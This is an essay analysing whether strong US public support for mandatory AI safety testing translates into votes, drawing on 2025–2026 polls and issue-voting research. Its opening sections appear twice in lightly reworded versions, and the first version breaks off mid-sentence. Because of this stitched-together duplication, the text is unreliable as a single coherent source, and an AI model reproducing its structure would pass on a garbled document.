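# Public support for AI safety testing as a voting issue: how strong it is and how much it matters

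## What would give public support for AI safety testing political force?

AI safety testing means checking an AI model for dangers before the public can use it. Testers might try to get the model to help build a weapon or hack a bank, or look at how it responds to children who confide in it. A testing mandate is a law that requires developers of powerful AI models to run such tests before release, or to let an independent body or the government run them. The United States has no such federal law.

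Developers can also test their models voluntarily, which can work as well as a mandate until testing becomes inconvenient. A company that tests by choice decides which dangers to look for, can cut the work short when a rival is about to launch, and can release the model whatever the results. Requiring companies to publish their results does little more than end the secrecy, since a company that tests for few dangers will have few findings to publish. Mandates also vary, mainly in what happens after a bad result. A weak mandate would require testing but let the developer decide whether to release the model, while a strong one would keep the model off the market until it passed.

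Most Americans support AI safety testing. *Americans Want the White House to Safety Test AI* reports a May 2026 poll by the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank, and YouGov, in which 90% of Trump voters and 79% of Harris voters favored testing AI models before release. The year before, Vigers and Lall reported in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 72% of adults in a Gallup survey wanted independent experts to run safety tests.

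Neither question was quite about a mandate. The Institute described testing as a White House proposal, which may have put off some Harris voters. When it left out the White House and asked about tests for national security and family well-being, the two camps were equally in favor. Gallup asked who should do the testing, so a person could pick independent experts and still think companies should be free to skip the tests. Even so, it is hard to find public hostility to a mandate in these numbers. Why, then, hasn't Congress passed one, if both parties' voters seem to want it?

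Public support for AI safety testing might gain political force if supporters voted on the issue, since politicians may have little to fear from people who agree with a policy but vote on other grounds. *Voting Behaviour and Public Opinion* (Schoen, 2014) describes this general mechanism, in which politicians have little reason to respond to public opinion unless citizens vote on policy.

### What a poll of support leaves out

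A typical poll measures *direction*, the side of a question a person takes. *Intensity* is how strongly the person holds that view. Pollsters measure it by offering "strongly support" as an answer, or by asking what the person would do or give up for the policy. *Salience* is how much an issue is on people's minds, compared with other issues, when they think about politics. *Issue voting* means choosing between candidates because of their positions on a particular issue. An *issue public* is the minority of people who care enough about one issue to follow it and act on it.

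Some of these can be present without the others. A retired nurse, for example, might strongly support a testing mandate and be willing to pay more for AI products to get one. Her opinion has a clear direction and high intensity, but she has not thought about AI since she was polled, and when politics comes up she talks about the price of insulin. Her neighbor, who writes software, reads about AI bills over lunch, so the subject is salient to him, but he supports a mandate only mildly. His sister belongs to the issue public and writes to her senator about a mandate every month, but even she cannot vote on the issue if both candidates for the seat have promised the same law.

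Salience is the hardest of these to measure. RePass (1971), in *Issue Salience and Party Choice*, argued that a question that only lets people agree or disagree cannot separate a real concern from a fleeting reaction. He preferred to let people name the problems that worried them. In 1960 and 1964 they named more than twenty-five issues each year, none of which had a very large following. RePass suggested that these small groups were the issue publics that Converse (1964) had described in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*. The groups could grow fast. Racial problems rose from 6% of the answers in 1960 to 21% in 1964, the year of the Civil Rights Act.

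The other approach is to ask people to rate how important each issue is to them, as Meier and Campbell (1979) did with a seven-point scale in *Issue Voting*. It is easier for an issue to look important this way, because people can give every issue a seven. AI can therefore get a high rating and still rank low when voters have to name one issue. But a policy that few people mention can still become law. Medicare accounted for under 4% of the answers in RePass's 1964 figures, and Congress enacted it soon after the election.

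### When an issue changes a vote

Most later work on issue voting responds to *The American Voter* (1960), in which Angus Campbell, Philip Converse, Warren Miller and Donald Stokes analyzed national surveys from the 1952 and 1956 presidential elections. They reasoned that an issue can affect someone's vote only if that person has a view on it, cares about it, and sees a difference between the two sides. Margolis (1977), in *From Confusion to Confusion*, lists a fourth requirement, that the voter must know what current policy is. According to RePass, on each of the book's sixteen issues only 18% to 36% of the public had an opinion, had some idea of what the government was doing, and saw a difference between the parties.

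Over the next decades, critics argued that the 1950s were unusually quiet politically, or that the survey questions were at fault. RePass, one of these critics, showed that about 60% of people who named an issue as their own concern saw a difference between the parties on it. Margolis replied that issue voting appeared to rise largely because newer studies measured it differently. In *The Study of Electoral Behavior*, Bartels (2008) reviewed half a century of this debate and sided with the original book, because he thought the critics had done little to weaken its central findings. The conditions for issue voting have held up well enough to apply to a testing mandate, though researchers disagree about how often voters meet them.

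*Having a view* is harder to establish than it seems, because people often answer survey questions on which they have no opinion. RePass recounts how Converse compared the answers that the same people gave in 1956, 1958 and 1960 to a question about leaving electric power and housing to private business. Converse calculated that about half the sample had answered at random, and another 30% had offered no opinion. Random answers cannot explain the support for testing, because they would split about evenly, and only 4% of voters in the Institute for Family Studies poll opposed the White House's plan. But many respondents may never have considered the matter before and may have said yes because testing a risky product sounds sensible.

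People's views on an issue should affect their votes mainly when they care about it. In *Government policy and citizen passion*, Krosnick (1990) found that people who attach great importance to an issue think about it often, see rival candidates as further apart on it, and base their preferences between presidential candidates on it. In this hopeful account of issue publics, most people ignore most issues, but each issue has some people who care about it and watch over it.

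Later evidence gives that account less support. In *More Important, but for What Exactly*, Leeper and Robison used eight sets of American election survey data from 1980 to 2008 to run 48 tests of whether people who called an issue important gave it more weight when choosing a president. The effect was positive and statistically significant in 8 of the 48 tests, where chance alone would produce two or three. In 12 it was negative. On average, closeness to a candidate on an issue counted for only about 5% more among people who rated the issue highly. They then ran an experiment in which people chose between invented candidates whose positions varied at random, and importance again made no consistent difference. Since most of the 48 results were in the expected direction, caring about an issue seems to increase its influence on votes, but only slightly and unreliably. We therefore can't infer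 how a voter will vote from her telling a pollster that AI safety matters a great deal to her.

*Seeing a difference* between candidates requires that one exist. Meier and Campbell listed this first among their own six conditions and noted that voters have no control over it. They monitored television news and campaign advertisements in 1972, perhaps the most issue-centered election in recent memory at the time, and found that Richard Nixon and George McGovern took different stands on six of the eleven issues they examined. The popularity of a testing mandate makes such a difference less likely. If nine in ten Trump voters and eight in ten Harris voters want testing, candidates of both parties have good reason to speak favorably of it, and the issue then gives voters no grounds for choosing between them.

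Voters can also miss real differences between candidates. According to Bartels, Columbia University researchers who followed voters in Elmira, New York, through the 1948 campaign found that people often ignored or misread their favorite candidate's position when it clashed with their own. A voter who thinks it obvious that AI models should be tested will probably assume her candidate agrees.

Margolis's extra condition, that voters know current policy, matters more for AI safety testing than for an issue like abortion. Someone who assumes the government already checks AI models, as it checks medicines, has no reason to punish a politician for failing to require testing.

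Meier and Campbell warn that a match between a voter's opinion and her candidate's does not prove issue voting, because she may have picked the candidate first and adopted the opinion afterwards. To see which came first, they interviewed the same voters in Syracuse, New York, three times during the 1972 campaign. A single poll could not settle this for AI safety testing, even if it showed that supporters of a mandate prefer candidates who back one.

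### Is testing an easy issue?

Carmines and Stimson (1980), in *The Two Faces of Issue Voting*, divided issues into "easy" and "hard". As Cizmar (2011) summarizes the division, the public grasps an easy issue emotionally, at gut level, while a hard one takes political sophistication and interest. Carmines and Stimson proposed that people who vote on easy issues are no more sophisticated than people who do not vote on issues at all. Cizmar's dissertation questions whether the division is as fixed as scholars assume. AI safety testing could in principle reach almost every voter if it is an easy issue, but will probably reach only the few who follow AI policy if it is a hard one.

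The bare idea looks easy. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, explained it with a comparison that needs no knowledge of computers: an AI model should prove safe before release, like a drug before the Food and Drug Administration. The Institute for Family Studies also offered respondents a list of eleven kinds of harm, from threats to national security to scams against the elderly, and majorities wanted tests for every one. That looks to me-

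## What would give public support for AI safety testing political force?

AI safety testing means probing an AI model for dangers before the public can use it. Testers might try to get the model to help build a weapon or hack a bank, or examine how it responds to children who confide in it. A testing mandate is a law that requires developers of powerful AI models to run such tests before release, or to let an independent body or the government run them. The United States has no such federal law.

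Voluntary testing can produce the same result as mandatory testing until it becomes inconvenient for the developer. A company that tests by choice picks which dangers to look for, can cut the tests short when a rival is about to launch, and can release the model whatever the results. A duty to publish test results would make the company disclose what it found but change little else, because the company could still choose to test for very little. Mandates differ mostly in what happens after a bad result. A weak mandate would require the tests but let the developer decide whether to release the model, while a strong one would keep the model off the market until it passed.

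Most Americans support safety testing for AI. In a May 2026 poll that the think tank Institute for Family Studies ran with YouGov, 90% of Trump voters and 79% of Harris voters favored testing AI models before release (*Americans Want the White House to Safety Test AI*). In 2025, Vigers and Lall reported in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 72% of adults in a Gallup survey wanted independent experts to run safety tests.

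Neither question was directly about a mandate. The Institute described testing as a White House proposal, which may have put off some Harris voters. When it left out the White House and asked about tests for national security and family well-being, the two camps were equally in favor. Gallup asked who should do the testing, so respondents could pick independent experts and still think companies should be free to skip the tests. Even so, these numbers show little sign of public hostility to a mandate. Why, then, has Congress not passed one, if both parties' voters seem to want it?

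Public support for AI safety testing might gain political force if people voted on the issue, since politicians have little to fear from people who agree with a policy but vote on other grounds. The political scientist Schoen (2014) makes the general point in *Voting Behaviour and Public Opinion* that citizens give politicians a reason to respond to public opinion when they vote on policy, and that this reason mostly disappears when they don't.

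### What a poll of support leaves out

A typical poll measures *direction*, the side of a question that a person takes. *Intensity* is how strongly the person holds that view. Pollsters measure it by offering "strongly support" as an answer, or by asking what the person would do or give up for the policy. *Salience* is how much an issue is on people's minds, compared with other issues, when they think about politics. *Issue voting* means choosing between candidates based on their positions on a particular issue. An *issue public* is the minority of people who care enough about one issue to follow it and act on it.

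A person can have some of these without the others. Imagine a retired nurse who strongly supports a testing mandate and would pay more for AI products to get one. Her opinion has a clear direction and high intensity, but the issue is not salient to her. She has not thought about AI since the poll, and when politics comes up she talks about the price of insulin. Her neighbor writes software and reads about AI bills over lunch, so the issue is salient to him, but he supports a mandate only mildly. His sister belongs to the issue public because she writes to her senator about a mandate every month, but even she cannot vote on the issue if both candidates for the seat have promised the same law.

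Salience is the hardest of these to measure. RePass (1971), in *Issue Salience and Party Choice*, argued that an agree/disagree question cannot separate a real concern from a fleeting reaction. He preferred to let people name the problems that worried them. In 1960 and 1964 they named more than twenty-five issues each year, none with a very large following. RePass suggested that the small groups of people concerned about each issue were the "issue publics" that Converse (1964) described in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*. These groups could grow fast. Racial problems rose from 6% of the answers in 1960 to 21% in 1964, the year of the Civil Rights Act.

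The other approach is to ask people to rate how important each issue is to them. *Issue Voting* (Meier and Campbell, 1979) did this with a seven-point scale. People can give every issue a seven, so AI can look important on a rating scale and still rank low when voters have to name one issue. Congress can still enact a policy that few voters mention. Medicare accounted for under 4% of the answers in RePass's 1964 figures, and Congress enacted it soon after the election.

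### When an issue changes a vote

Most later work on the subject responds to *The American Voter* (1960), in which Angus Campbell, Philip Converse, Warren Miller and Donald Stokes analyzed national surveys from the 1952 and 1956 presidential elections. They reasoned that an issue can affect someone's vote only if that person has a view on it, cares about it, and sees a difference between the two sides. Margolis (1977), in *From Confusion to Confusion*, also lists a fourth requirement, that the voter know what current policy is. According to RePass, on each of the book's sixteen issues only 18% to 36% of the public had an opinion, had some idea of what the government was doing, and saw a difference between the parties.

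For decades afterward, critics argued that the 1950s were unusually quiet politically or that the questions were flawed. RePass, one of these critics, had a point, since about 60% of people did see a difference between the parties on issues they named themselves. Margolis replied that the apparent rise in issue voting came largely from how the newer studies measured it. Bartels (2008), in *The Study of Electoral Behavior*, reviewed half a century of this debate and sided with the original book, whose central findings he thought the critics had barely weakened. The dispute is over how often voters meet the conditions, which have themselves held up well enough to apply to a testing mandate.

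People often answer survey questions without *having a view*. RePass describes how Converse compared the answers that the same people gave in 1956, 1958 and 1960 to a question about leaving electric power and housing to private business. Converse calculated that about half the sample had answered at random, and another 30% had offered no opinion. Random answers can't explain the support for testing, because people who answer at random split about evenly, and only 4% of voters in the Institute for Family Studies poll opposed the White House's plan. But many respondents may never have considered the matter before and may have said yes because testing a risky product sounds sensible.

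People's views on an issue should affect their votes if they care enough about it. Krosnick (1990), in *Government policy and citizen passion*, found that people who attach great importance to an issue think about it often, see rival candidates as further apart on it, and tend to choose between presidential candidates based on it. In this hopeful account, most people ignore most issues, but each issue has an "issue public", a group of people who care about it and keep watch over it.

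Later evidence gives that account less support. In *More Important, but for What Exactly*, Leeper and Robison used American election surveys from 1980 to 2008 to test 48 times whether people who called an issue important relied on it more when choosing a president. The effect was positive and statistically significant in 8 of the 48 tests, where chance alone would produce two or three. It was negative in 12. On average, closeness to a candidate on an issue counted for only about 5% more among people who rated the issue highly. They then ran a candidate-choice experiment, in which people choose between invented candidates whose positions vary at random, and importance again made no consistent difference. Since most of the 48 results did point in the expected direction, caring about an issue seems to make people rely on it slightly more, but not reliably. A pollster therefore can't tell how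 a voter will vote from her saying that AI safety matters a great deal to her.

Voters can *see a difference* between candidates only if there is one. Meier and Campbell list this first among their six conditions and note that voters have no control over it. They monitored television news and campaign advertisements in 1972, in their view perhaps the most issue-centered election in recent history, and found that Richard Nixon and George McGovern took different stands on six of the eleven issues they examined. The popularity of a testing mandate makes such a difference less likely. If nine in ten Trump voters and eight in ten Harris voters want testing, candidates of both parties have good reason to speak in favor of it, and if they all do, voters can't use the issue to choose between them.

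Voters can also miss a real difference between candidates. Bartels recalls that Columbia University researchers who followed voters in Elmira, New York, through the 1948 campaign found that people often ignored or misread their favorite candidate's position when it clashed with their own. A voter who thinks AI models should obviously be tested will probably assume that her candidate agrees.

Knowing current policy, which is on Margolis's list of conditions, may matter more for AI safety testing than for an issue like abortion. Someone who assumes the government already checks AI models, as it checks medicines, has no reason to punish a politician for failing to require testing.

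Meier and Campbell warn that agreement between a voter and her candidate does not prove issue voting, because she may have picked the candidate first and adopted the opinion afterwards. To see which came first, they interviewed the same voters in the Syracuse area of New York three times during the 1972 campaign. A single poll could show that supporters of a testing mandate prefer candidates who back one, but not whether the opinion or the choice of candidate came first.

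### Is testing an easy issue?

Carmines and Stimson (1980), in *The Two Faces of Issue Voting*, divided issues into "easy" and "hard", and proposed that people who vote on easy issues are no more sophisticated than people who do not vote on issues at all. According to the summary by Cizmar (2011), who examined whether this division exists and how fixed it is, the public grasps easy issues emotionally, while hard issues require political sophistication and interest. AI safety testing could in principle matter to almost every voter if it is an easy issue, but if it is a hard one, it will probably matter only to the few who follow AI policy.

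The basic idea of AI safety testing seems easy to understand. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, explained that an AI model should be proven safe before release, as a drug must be before the Food and Drug Administration approves it. When the Institute for Family Studies asked about eleven kinds of harm, majorities wanted tests for every one. This suggests that respondents were endorsing testing in principle, because they would probably have rejected a few tests if they had been weighing the cost of each.

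Safety testing seems easy to approve of but hard to vote on, because people can support it without agreeing on the details. In the Gallup survey, where people could evidently pick more than one tester, 72% chose independent experts, but only 48% chose the government and 37% the companies themselves. A bill has to specify who does the testing, which models it covers and what counts as failing. A candidate who says "I support rigorous safety testing" may mean mandatory or voluntary testing, and voters need to know the difference to notice the ambiguity.

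Schoen distinguishes position issues, on which the parties want different policies, from valence issues such as peace and prosperity, on which nearly everyone wants the same thing and the parties compete over who can deliver it. A testing mandate is a position issue, but the broader goal of AI that does not hurt people is a valence issue because nearly everyone shares it. Schoen reports that valence issues generally move more votes, and that voters judge parties more on past performance than on promises. Anger at whoever held office when an AI system did serious damage might therefore move more votes than approval of a promised testing law.

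### A worked example

A candidate could lose votes by backing a popular policy, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 voters favor a testing mandate, 80 oppose it and 120 have no view. One candidate backs the mandate and the other opposes it. Only 3% of the supporters vote on the issue, but 40% of the opponents do, perhaps because they work for AI companies and fear for their jobs. If all of these people would otherwise have voted the other way, the candidate who backs the mandate gains 24 votes and loses 32.

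The candidate who backs the mandate gains 24 votes (3% of the 800 supporters) and loses 32 (40% of the 80 opponents), a net loss of eight votes even though 80% of the electorate agrees with her. The other 776 supporters base their votes on something else.

Small changes in these numbers would reverse the result. Supporters outnumber opponents ten to one, so opponents have to be more than ten times as likely to vote on the issue for her to lose votes by backing it. Here they are about thirteen times as likely. If 4% of supporters voted on it instead of 3%, she would gain as many votes as she lost, and at 5% she would come out eight votes ahead. The size of the opposition matters just as much. The Institute for Family Studies found 82% of voters in favor of the White House's plan and 4% against, a ratio of about twenty to one. With 820 supporters and 40 opponents, the same 3% and 40% would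 mean she gained about 25 votes and lost 16.

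## How strongly do people hold their views on AI safety testing?

About half of Americans say they strongly support safety tests for powerful AI models, and very few strongly oppose them. There is much less evidence that supporters act on this view or follow the politics of the laws they say they want.

Three surveys between May and July 2026 let respondents say they "strongly" supported a policy. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) summarizes a survey of 1,690 adults that the polling firm conducted at its own expense. For the *National Tracking Poll* (2026), Morning Consult interviewed 750 Republican voters on behalf of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI rules. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sponsored MassINC Polling Group's *Anthropic AI Survey* (2026), which covers 1,264 registered voters in Massachusetts.

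| Poll | Policy | Strongly support | Strongly oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | Companies must publish safety test results | 55% | 3% |
| Verasight | Independent experts must review models before release | 53% | about 3% |
| Verasight | Government may block a risky system | 45% | 6% |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Government may test models before release | 47% | 5% |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Companies must undergo independent audits | 50% | 2% |
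| MassINC Polling Group | State package of AI safety rules | 51% | 7% |
| MassINC Polling Group | Companies must regularly check for serious harms | 70% | 4% |

Only one of these policies, independent review before release, is clearly a testing mandate. The Republican voters were reacting to a plan that would allow the government to test models, which might not require companies to cooperate. The audits could happen after release, and in Massachusetts the companies would do the checking themselves.

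Strong support is also lower when a policy has consequences for companies. Verasight's respondents were less supportive of letting the government block a risky system than of having experts review it. In Massachusetts, 70% strongly supported regular checks, while 56% strongly supported fines of up to $1 million per violation. A law that could keep a model off the market would probably start with fewer strong supporters than a law that only required tests.

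Two of the three sponsors had a stake in the results. Americans for Responsible Innovation had written to the White House that same week to recommend mandatory testing, according to Rocco in *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House's AI Oversight Proposals*. Its questionnaire opened with a question about terrorists and hostile governments exploiting AI, which may have made respondents more cautious. Anthropic has long favored stronger government oversight than many of its competitors, according to the Boston broadcaster GBH, and Massachusetts leans Democratic. Still, most of the figures in both polls are close to those from Verasight, which has no obvious stake. The Republican question about government testing also said President Trump was considering it, but independent audits got slightly more support without any mention of him.

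### What "strongly support" can show

Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) gave respondents four answers to choose from on each policy: strongly support, support, oppose and strongly oppose. It had no middle option and no "don't know", so someone who had never thought about AI testing still had to take a side. The 89% who supported independent review therefore include an unknown number of people with no real opinion.

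The "strongly support" figure is less vulnerable to this problem, because a person with no opinion could pick plain "support". Respondents also didn't answer "strongly" to everything. When Verasight asked half of its sample about a senator's proposal to make AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a public fund, only 21% strongly supported it and 12% strongly opposed it. Among Massachusetts voters, 24% strongly supported a state fund for AI innovation and 18% strongly opposed it. People seem to have felt more strongly about safety rules than about other AI policies in the same surveys.

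People can say they "strongly" support a policy without giving anything up, so their answers don't measure what they would sacrifice for it or whether they care more about it than about their rent. Urgency questions, like importance ratings, let people give every issue the top answer. In a Fox News poll, 40% of registered voters called AI regulation in general extremely urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

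A question with a trade-off tells us more about how strongly people hold their views. In the 2025 Gallup survey, Vigers and Lall found that 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. But this trade-off was easy to accept, since few people would notice slower AI development in their own lives. Asking whether they would still want the rules if a chatbot cost $5 more a month would be a harder test.

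Older people support AI safety testing most strongly. In Verasight's survey, 63% of people aged 65 and over strongly supported mandatory disclosure of test results, compared with 47% of people under 30. The gap on independent review was almost as large, at 60% to 45%. Older people are also the least likely to use AI, with 34% of the oldest group never using AI tools, compared with 16% of the youngest. Their strong support probably comes more from general wariness than from anything they have seen an AI model do. Older Americans also vote at higher rates, which matters more to a politician than the reason for their support.

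### Strong views about unfamiliar laws

In *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), Verasight asked respondents about a public dispute in June 2026 between Anthropic and the US government over the safety of a new model. When asked whom they trusted more to determine whether the model was safe, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic, but 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Thirty-five percent were unsure who should have the final say in such disputes generally.

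Because 55% of the sample strongly support disclosure and 56% don't know enough about the dispute, at least about a fifth of the strong supporters must be in both groups. The true share is probably much higher, because it would be that low only if nearly everyone who did know enough about the dispute also strongly supported disclosure.

The Massachusetts poll shows this more clearly because it asked voters how much they had heard about the laws they were supporting. MassINC Polling Group found that 81% of voters had heard "not very much" or "nothing at all" about state lawmakers' efforts to write safety rules for powerful AI systems. Yet 51% strongly supported the proposed package once the interviewer described it. So at least six in ten of these strong supporters had heard little or nothing about the effort beforehand.

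People may sincerely believe that AI models need testing without having heard of a bill that would require it, just as someone can be quite certain that new drugs need testing without being able to name a drug trial. But a voter who has not heard of a bill cannot hold her legislator's vote on it against him. Strong support of this kind is a reaction to a description, and a politician who ignores it may face no consequences until someone repeats the description during a campaign.

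### Does support survive a change of wording?

People who hold a view firmly should give roughly the same answer when a pollster words the question differently. The AI Policy Institute, which polls on AI policy, tested this in its own June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels. It asked about federal oversight of AI in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78% (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026).

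The range is partly misleading because the eight questions describe different policies. The 78% is for mandatory "guardrails" over no regulation, and that question doesn't mention testing. Of the question wordings in AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), the closest to a testing mandate was about a bill requiring safety tests before release, which 71% supported and 13% opposed. When respondents had to choose between required and voluntary government review, 65% chose required and 22% voluntary. The lowest figure, 59% to 23%, came from a question about government experts testing models for national security risks.

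Support for testing itself varied by about 12 points, and who does the testing probably explains part of the difference. Democrats and Republicans backed the bill equally, at 72% each. When the question was about testing by the federal government, then under a Republican president, Republican support was 65% and Democratic support was 56%. Some Democrats seem to want testing, but not by a Republican administration.

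These results suggest that most people are firm about which side they are on. Several questions included an argument against the policy, typically that it would slow innovation or give the government too much control, and a majority still supported oversight every time. Younger voters were the least settled, with only 50% of people aged 18 to 34 preferring required review to voluntary review.

The survey didn't measure intensity, because none of its eight questions offered "strongly" as an answer. It did offer "not sure", which between 12% and 18% of voters chose. Opposition to the testing bill was 13%, close to the 11% who opposed independent review in Verasight's survey, but support was 18 points lower than in Verasight's. The samples and questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people with no opinion mostly choose "support" when a pollster makes them pick a side.

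Another of the institute's results shows how much an answer can depend on the alternative. A temporary ban on building AI systems more powerful than today's won 63% to 17% against no regulation, but lost 66% to 21% against mandatory guardrails. Most of the people who chose the ban in the first case were evidently rejecting the lack of regulation. Testing has mainly been compared with weak alternatives, such as voluntary review or trusting companies to set their own standards. The survey did not ask voters to choose between a testing mandate and a milder law, such as one that only required companies to publish their safety plans. Opponents of a mandate could well offer voters that choice.

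*Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, tested support harder by having 1,202 adults read a briefing and then five arguments for and five against a strong mandate. Under the mandate, AI programs that failed government or independent tests could not go into general use. The proposal covered AI that makes decisions about matters like loans, hiring and medical coverage, so the results are only indirect evidence of views on testing the most powerful models for dangers.

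Between 59% and 69% of respondents found each argument against the mandate convincing, and the most effective one was that federal officials would build their own biases into the tests. But between 77% and 84% found each argument in favor convincing, and 79% favored the proposal. On an acceptability scale from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable", 70% gave it a 6 or higher. Because respondents gave their verdict only after evaluating the arguments, the survey can't show how many changed their minds.

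In a campaign, unlike in a questionnaire, voters also hear arguments from people they already like or dislike. In Verasight's stock-transfer question, half the sample read that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed the transfer, and the other half read only that "a Senator" had. Naming Sanders reduced Republican support from 59% to 48%. A testing mandate does not yet have a famous partisan sponsor, and it might lose some support if it gained one. Support from AI companies might not help either, since 43% of Verasight's respondents thought the industry's own proposals for regulation were mainly meant to benefit the companies.

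### What supporters do

Strong feelings about a policy should sometimes lead people to act. None of the polls described above recorded whether supporters had contacted Congress, given money, joined a group or gone to a protest because of AI, so they don't show whether the strong supporters are active campaigners or people who never thought about the matter again.

Most people rarely contact their representatives about any subject. Neblo (2025) told Congress in *The Future of Constituent Engagement* that only one in seven eligible citizens had contacted their representative in the past year. He added that silence does not imply satisfaction, because many people stay silent out of frustration and a belief that Congress does not care what they think. If Congress received few letters about AI safety testing, that would therefore be weak evidence that people don't mind going without it.

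The campaign group ControlAI says it has helped citizens send more than 195,000 messages about AI to elected officials. If all of them had gone to Congress, each of the 535 members would have received about 360. There were probably fewer senders than messages, because one person can write to a representative and two senators. The messages asked for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, and someone who wants a ban may see testing as a poor substitute.

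Mass campaigns can also have less influence than the number of messages suggests. *Talking to Congress*, a project on whether constituents can influence AI policy, reports that congressional staff repeatedly said they preferred personal messages constituents wrote themselves. It still rates letters, emails and calls as nearly as effective as meetings.

One campaign does concern a testing mandate, but its call script never mentions testing. 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act* gives people a script for phoning their representative about a House bill that would, among other things, require testing before deployment. The script asks the representative to make sure companies can regain control of their technology in an emergency. An office that logged such a call would have no reason to count it as support for a testing mandate.

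People have been more active in opposing data centers, the large buildings full of computers that run AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 44% of adults strongly opposed new data centers in their area in June and July 2026, a smaller share than strongly supported independent review in Verasight's survey. Yet protesters had rallied against data centers in dozens of states, and New York and Texas had paused permits for large ones.

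The most likely explanation is that a data center gives its opponents something specific to act on. It has an address, the neighbors can attend a hearing, and they can see whether they won. Supporters of a testing mandate want action that Congress has not yet taken, and they have no particular day or place to show up. Two polls can therefore find equal percentages of people who feel "strongly" even when one group is much more politically active than the other.

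### Do the same people keep the same view?

The overall shares of people for and against AI regulation have barely changed. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reported on an AI Policy Institute poll from early 2025, in which 73% chose safety mandates and 7% chose no regulation. In June 2026, when the institute described the mandates somewhat differently, the figures were 78% and 8%. Many people could still have switched views between polls, because the total stays the same if 100 people abandon a view and 100 others adopt it. Totals would also hold steady if people were answering at random.

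Only repeated interviews with the same people can rule this out. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) interviewed 1,241 adults twice, in February or March and again in June or July. It then calculated the correlation between their first and second answers, where 0 means the first answer doesn't help predict the second and 1 means it predicts the second perfectly. The correlation was 0.64 for whether AI would be good or bad for the country, only slightly below the 0.66 for a factual question about how often people used AI.

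People's general views on AI are about as stable over four months as their reports of their own habits, which means their answers are far from random. The correlation for views on local data centers was lower, at 0.55, but opposition rose by 12 points over that period, so many people must really have changed their minds.

There is less evidence about views on regulation. The share of these people who said the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by 3.4 points between the interviews, which is within the range that chance could produce. The center published no correlation for this question, so many people could still have changed their answers in opposite directions. It did not ask about testing, and there seem to be no repeated interviews on that subject. Individual views on a testing mandate may well be as stable as views on AI in general, but they could also be less stable,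 since most people have had fewer occasions to think about it.

### Who is strongly opposed?

Strong opposition to testing is rare in every group the polls report separately. In Verasight's survey, 3% of respondents strongly opposed disclosure. That is about 50 people, too few to say much about who they are. People under 30 were the most likely to oppose disclosure, at 17%, but only 2% of them did so strongly. Among Republican voters in Morning Consult's poll, 5% strongly opposed government testing.

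A somewhat larger group of Republicans dislikes safety rules of any kind. Americans for Responsible Innovation asked its sample to choose between statements by two Trump administration officials. Twelve percent sided with David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, who said "we've got to let the private sector cook", while 71% preferred Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's promise to keep things safe. In a separate question, 12% wanted companies to release AI systems without even voluntary testing standards. Neither question measured how strongly people held these views.

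Even 3% of American adults is about eight million people, and they could matter a great deal if they were as active as opponents of gun control have often been. But these polls contain no evidence that ordinary opponents of AI testing are organized or even know of one another.

The organized opposition to AI regulation comes mainly from industry. Urwin, in *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*, describes how two former members of Congress set up super PACs to elect supporters of stronger AI rules and faced a fight with pro-AI groups. (Super PACs are political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate their spending with them.)

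Industry is also divided. Anthropic paid for a poll that helped the case for state safety rules, and by September 2026 OpenAI was lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Such endorsements don't show how hard a company would resist a strong testing mandate, because it can ask for safety requirements and still fight a law that would let the government block its next model.

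## Where does AI rank among the issues voters care about?

Despite the strong support for safety tests, very few Americans name AI when pollsters ask which issue matters most. More choose it when they can pick several issues, but just before the November 2026 election it still ranked far behind the economy, health care and the war with Iran. Most rankings list "artificial intelligence" or "data centers" rather than safety testing, so even a high rank for AI would not show that voters care about a testing mandate.

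### In voters' own words

In a *most-important-issue question*, pollsters ask people for the single issue that matters most, either in their own words or from a list. Answers in people's own words better show how much AI is on their minds, because a list that includes AI reminds them of it.

In July 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 1,793 adults which one issue they most wanted their district's candidates for Congress to talk about. Two percent gave an answer about technology or AI (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026, *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*). Twenty-seven percent named an economic issue, and about half of those people named the cost of living. Another 27% gave no answer or weren't sure.

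Many familiar issues did no better than AI. Health care and foreign policy got 4% each, crime got 2%, and education and the environment got 1% each. Because people could name only one issue and so many named the economy, the other issues got small shares, so AI's exact rank matters less than its distance from the top. The results also may not show what voters care about most, because Pew asked what candidates should discuss. Someone might want to hear about AI because candidates rarely mention it, while a voter who cares most about abortion may already know where the candidates stand.

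In May 2026, Napolitan News Service asked 2,000 registered voters more directly which issue was most important. *In Their Own Words* (Napolitan News Service, 2026) reports that 33% named the economy, a combined 24% named Iran, foreign policy or war, and 12% named politics. AI was not among the issues it reported. In the survey that Napolitan News Service (2026) published a month later, the economy was nearly unchanged at 34%, but foreign affairs had dropped to 15%.

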